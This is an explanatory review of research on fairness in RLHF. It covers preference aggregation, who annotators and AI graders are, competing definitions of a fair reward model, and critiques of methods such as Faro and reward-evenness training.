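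Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* that pooling raters' preferences is an unfair procedure, regardless of its outputs, because common preferences dominate the training objective. They simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, while separate models for three inferred groups predicted 67.9%. The separate models also narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

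The test supports separating conflicting preferences, but not the explanation that a majority dominated. Each group had 20 raters, although one group is labeled the majority. The single model did worse than a coin toss, so it was a weak comparison. With roughly 80 test comparisons per group, the gap could have narrowed by chance. The researchers did not train a policy, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

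To study real disagreement, Ali and colleagues collected ratings of chatbot answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Raters of the same answer gave different scores in 85% of cases, though this includes differences as small as one point on a five-point scale. They then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to fit people's preferences without a separate reward model.

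| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. Part of that advantage may come from more training data, since each answer had about three ratings. The unanimous set was especially small, with only about 15% of the answers. Averaging and using one person's rating both give one rating per answer, so comparing them is cleaner, and averaging still did much better. An average keeps some information about how strongly people objected, which a majority vote discards.

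The experiment measured the toxicity of the new answers using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. It shows that discarding disagreement can make a model less safe by that measure. It didn't test whether people in the minority were more satisfied with the answers, and none of the five methods was max-min or a welfare function over groups.

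## Human feedback: who gives it, and whether reward models are fair

A rule for combining preferences can only account for people who gave feedback. Max-min training, for example, protects the worst-off group among the annotators but does nothing for a group that no annotator belongs to.

### Who the annotators are

Developers seldom publish this information. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographics, and uses PRISM, one of the few that do. At the end of 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for the dataset (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Each participant answered a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with models from a pool of 21. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant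 rated every answer on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The dataset links each of the 8,011 conversations to a participant's profile.

The researchers matched their UK and US samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, which required at least 300 people per country. In a sample of 300, a group that makes up 1% of the population contributes about three people, too few to learn what the group prefers. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 national studies so that countries with many online workers would not dominate. The participants are still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them speak English. Paying them £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each came to roughly £16,000 in total, so cost probably isn't what stops large developers from collecting such data.

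Commercial feedback now comes partly from professionals. The Chinese news article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026) describes people who write ideal answers and detailed criteria for grading a chatbot's attempts. Mercor, which supplies such workers and has had OpenAI and Anthropic as clients, says about 30,000 work through its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees among these workers. Both articles describe the workers' careers but don't give their ages, ethnicities or countries.

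The people who judge a chatbot may also differ from its users. A former content marketer in the Chinese article rated conversations in which users, apparently from Malaysia and Vietnam, were practicing English. Among other things, she judged whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate.

### Whether background predicts people's answers

An unrepresentative group of annotators matters less if background has little effect on people's answers, and the evidence on this is mixed. In PRISM, some traits were statistically significantly linked to the subjects people raised, but every subject was raised by people from varied backgrounds. Participants mostly agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided over whether it should reflect their values, and their ratings for this averaged 54 and varied widely.

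*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments, with ten people choosing between two actions in each scenario. People chose the action that displayed a given trait at similar rates in every demographic group the study recorded. But similar overall rates can hide disagreement, since two groups may each choose the cautious action half the time but in different scenarios. The paper recommends a larger and more culturally varied sample.

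Matching annotators to the census also can't capture all disagreement, since Ali and colleagues found that people of the same gender or ethnicity often disagreed about which answers were toxic.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often construct an opinion on the spot or interpret the same question differently, so some recorded preferences may not be real preferences. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. A developer who filters annotators this way should check whom the filter removes. For instance, if people working in a second language are less consistent, it will remove more of them.

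### People and AI graders

Developers can also use models, called AI graders, to score or compare answers in place of annotators. Two Anthropic documents from 2026 confirm that people still give feedback, but not what share of the preference judgments came from them. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that workers from data platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but the passage doesn't give their number, countries or demographics. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used in RL, feedback that users send through buttons, and synthetic data from other models.

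Data that a developer buys as human feedback may include some judgments by AI. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors audit them for AI use, and several people who reviewed ChatGPT prompts reportedly lost their jobs over it.

With AI graders, representation depends less on who compares the answers and more on who wrote the grader's criteria or supplied its training data. AI grading can also remove disagreement before anyone fits a reward model. In the earlier example, annotators preferred answer A in 66% of comparisons. A grader that always gave the most likely verdict would choose A every time, so the data would not show the minority's preference. A grader that reported a probability could avoid this. An advantage of written criteria is that outsiders can examine them if the developer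 publishes them.

A language model used as a grader may also judge more like some people than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models with human annotators on content moderation. In model profiles built from three of its four datasets, the models were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. With the fourth dataset, the pattern varied by model. The two groups differ in age, gender and region, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters. But if a developer used such a model as a grader, its leaning would affect every comparison it made.

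### Three meanings of a fair reward model

Researchers use "fair" for three different properties:

- **Equal accuracy for groups of annotators:** the reward model predicts the choices of women as well as those of men, for example.
- **Equal scores for texts by or about different groups:** equally good texts receive the same average score, whichever group they come from or describe.
- **Unbiased output:** the trained chatbot doesn't stereotype people or give some groups worse answers.

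A reward model can be equally accurate for different groups of people and still lead to biased output. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether Alice or Bob is better at maths, with "unknown" as a third option. Suppose 80% of the women and 80% of the men who compare answers prefer "Bob" to "unknown". A reward model that ranks "Bob" higher predicts both groups' preferences equally well, but a chatbot trained on it will repeat the stereotype.

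Equal accuracy can also exist alongside very unequal scores. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, trained an ordinary reward model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The model predicted 74.4% of the helpfulness choices and 73.2% of the harmlessness choices, but its average scores were far apart:

| Type of data | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
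|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −1.39 | −2.26 |
| Harmlessness | −4.15 | −5.23 |

On average, even the rejected answers in the helpfulness data scored higher than the preferred answers in the harmlessness data. These are types of data, not groups of people, but a reward model could similarly score texts about one group higher than texts about another.

Unequal scores don't necessarily bias the output, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The gap matters when a developer compares scores across prompts. For example, a developer who kept only answers scoring above −3 for further training would keep the average rejected helpfulness answer and discard the average preferred harmlessness answer.

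### A benchmark of scores across eight fields

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models give equal average scores to texts from different groups. Many bias tests change "he" to "she" in an otherwise identical prompt, but Song and colleagues wanted a test that would also work when groups ask different questions.

The researchers collected 2,000 papers from each of eight fields on arXiv, an online archive of research papers. The fields were physics, mathematics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering, system science, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response was the paper's actual abstract. Because experts wrote all the abstracts, the researchers assumed that the abstracts were equally good and that a fair reward model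 would give every field the same average score.

None of the eight reward models scored all fields equally. The researchers used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between fields with the variation within them, and found statistically significant differences for every model. For each model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly. With 16,000 abstracts, however, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. The last column of the table, calculated from the published test results, shows how much of the variation in scores field explains. The rank comes from RewardBench, a benchmark of how well reward models pick the better answer.

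| Reward model | RewardBench rank | Largest gap, relative to average score | Variation due to field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1 | 12% | 16% |
| ArmoRM | 2 | 10% | 3% |
| GRM | 8 | 82% | 6% |
| FsfairX | 12 | 112% | 9% |
| Eurus-RM | 16 | 40% | 6% |
| Tulu-v2.5 | 19 | 263% | 14% |
| RM-Mistral | 22 | 111% | 11% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 87% | 18% |

Song and colleagues conclude that better models tend to be fairer, because the top two have the smallest gaps relative to their average scores. But adding a constant to all of a model's scores changes that measure without changing the model's preferences. If two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the overall average, and adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9%. The share of variation isn't affected by adding a constant, and by that measure Nemotron, the best model on RewardBench, is the second least fair. The other seven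 models roughly follow the tendency, so it may be real, but eight models are too few to establish it.

The benchmark's choice of groups is a more basic weakness. Song and colleagues treat academic fields as demographic groups on the grounds that people in an occupation share an identity. But a physics abstract doesn't indicate its author's age, race or gender, and a user who asks for one need not be a physicist. The benchmark therefore measures differences between fields. Some of these may come from conventions such as the length of an abstract, and others from shifts in reward that apply equally to every answer to a prompt and so don't change which answer scores highest.

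Average scores across the fields followed nearly the same pattern in Nemotron and five of the other seven models, with correlations above 0.8. This suggests a common cause, possibly similar training data. A more informative test would compare each expert abstract with a deliberately worsened version, to see whether the reward model detects differences in quality equally well in every field.

### Sharing out rewards evenly

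Ouyang and colleagues treat reward as a resource to divide among comparisons. For comparison $i$, let $a_i$ be the preferred answer's lead in score over the rejected one. Ordinary training maximizes the average of $\log \sigma(a_i)$, which they call the utility, $U$. They also measure how evenly the leads are spread:

$$F = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

This is Jain's index multiplied by the number of comparisons. Two leads of 2 give a Jain's index of 1, while leads of 1 and 3 give 0.8.

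One version of the method, the regularizer, maximizes $U + wF$, where the weight $w$ was usually 0.1. The other, the coefficient, maximizes $U \cdot F^{\kappa}$. The coefficient promotes evenness only if $\kappa$ is negative, because $U$ is an average of log probabilities and is therefore negative. With a positive $\kappa$, a larger $F$ would make the product more negative, so training would favor uneven leads.

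Neither version directly targets the gap in the HH-RLHF scores. Adding 3 points to every harmlessness score would remove most of that gap but leave every lead, and therefore $F$, unchanged. The average leads were already similar, at 0.87 for helpfulness and 1.08 for harmlessness. The adjusted reward models gave the two types of data more similar scores, but the formula doesn't require this, so it might not happen with other data.

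Accuracy hardly changed. On HH-RLHF, it was 73.8% for the ordinary model, 73.6% with the regularizer and 74.0% with the coefficient. Ouyang and colleagues also scored pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The ordinary model tended to score the more stereotypical sentence higher. The adjusted models' scores differed less, which is evidence that they score texts about different groups more equally.

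The researchers then added the same fairness terms to direct preference optimization and trained chatbots. They measured how often a judge preferred each chatbot's answers to those of a reference model, after correcting for length. With the fairness terms, this win rate rose from 16.7% to 20.5% for a LLaMA3 model and from 18.9% to 21.1% for a Qwen2.5 model. A simpler method that only discourages long answers reached 20.9% and 20.0%, so much of the gain may come from reducing a bias towards length. Ouyang and colleagues define fairness as evenly distributed rewards, not as the absence of social bias. They did not test the chatbots for social bias, so the higher win rates are not evidence that the answers became fairer in that sense.

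### Constraints for groups of annotators

Choi and colleagues' method, Faro, aims at equal accuracy for groups of annotators. It treats reward modeling as a classification problem, in which the model must say which of two answers the annotator preferred. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice. Developers can impose one of three constraints:

- **Demographic parity:** the average $p$ may differ between groups only by a set amount. If the average is 0.70 for women and 0.62 for men, the model breaks a limit of 0.05.
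- **Equalized odds:** the same limit applies separately to comparisons the model ranks correctly and to those it ranks wrongly.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** the same limit applies among people who share a trait that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age.

Faro's constraints do less than their names imply. In lending, demographic parity compares approval rates across groups, but in Faro it compares how well the model predicts for each group. Equalized odds normally separates cases by the correct answer, but here the correct answer is always the annotator's choice, so Faro separates them by whether the model predicted it. The counterfactual constraint does not estimate what would happen if a person belonged to another group.

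Training alternates between two steps:

1. Fit the reward model to minimize its prediction error plus a penalty for each broken constraint.
2. Raise the penalties for constraints that are still broken, and lower the others.

In symbols, with $L$ for the prediction error and $c$ for the permitted gap, the method solves

$$\min_r \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(r) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\text{gap}_i - c).$$

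To save computation, Faro compares every group with a single reference group. Three genders and three employment categories make nine combined groups, so this requires 8 comparisons instead of 36. The drawback is that two groups can each be within 0.05 of the reference group but 0.10 apart from each other.

Choi and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained reward model can break its constraints. One part of the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from the smallest group. Ignoring constants, at 95% confidence it is about 0.17 for 100 comparisons and 0.017 for 10,000, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities. The proof also relies on convexity, which neural networks generally lack.

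### What the tests of Faro measured

The researchers first tested the constraints on a standard census task, predicting who has a job. Compared with an ordinary classifier, the parity constraint reduced the gap between groups from 3.7 to 0.7 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%. Adjusting the ordinary classifier's decisions afterwards reduced the gap only to 2.6 points. These results support using the constraints for classification, but the task involves no human feedback.

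For language models, the researchers trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people. The ambiguous questions give too little information to answer, and the correct choice is to say so. The table shows the bias scores on these questions, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Original | Parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
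| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case, while accuracy on the same questions changed by −1.3 to +4.4 points. In a second test, the reward model picked one of ten answers to prompts that mention people's identities. For Gemma with equalized odds, the chosen answers were 19% as toxic as answers sampled directly. For the other two models, they were at least 90% as toxic under every constraint.

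The BBQ results don't show that the constraints caused the improvement, because the baseline is the original language model. Training any reward model on PRISM might have reduced bias, so the right comparison would have been a reward model trained on the same data without constraints. It is also unclear why the constraints should help, since they concern who the annotators are, while BBQ measures stereotypes about the people in a question. As the maths example shows, a model can predict every annotator group's preferences equally well and still prefer the stereotyped answer.

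### Whether a fairer reward model makes a fairer chatbot

None of these experiments answers this question. Song and colleagues did not train a chatbot, Ouyang and colleagues did not test their chatbot for social bias, and Choi and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among existing answers.

Choi and colleagues offer a theorem that a policy trained on a Faro reward model is at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward model, apart from a small error. The proof assumes that a smaller gap between groups in the reward model always leads to a smaller gap in the policy, which is not true in general.

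Suppose two groups each ask two questions, and every question has two answers that the starting model gives equally often. For group A, the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other answer on both questions. For group B, the differences are 0 and 3.2 points. The average $p$ is 0.73 for both groups, so the reward model satisfies demographic parity. But with a drift penalty of τ = 0.1, the trained policy gives group A its preferred answer almost every time and group B only 75% of the time.

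Suppose another reward model has leads of 1 on both of group A's questions and 0.5 on both of group B's. Its parity gap is 11 points, but the policy trained on it gives both groups their preferred answers more than 99% of the time. RL magnifies small leads but cannot magnify a lead of zero, so a developer has to test the chatbot itself to find out whether it is fair.
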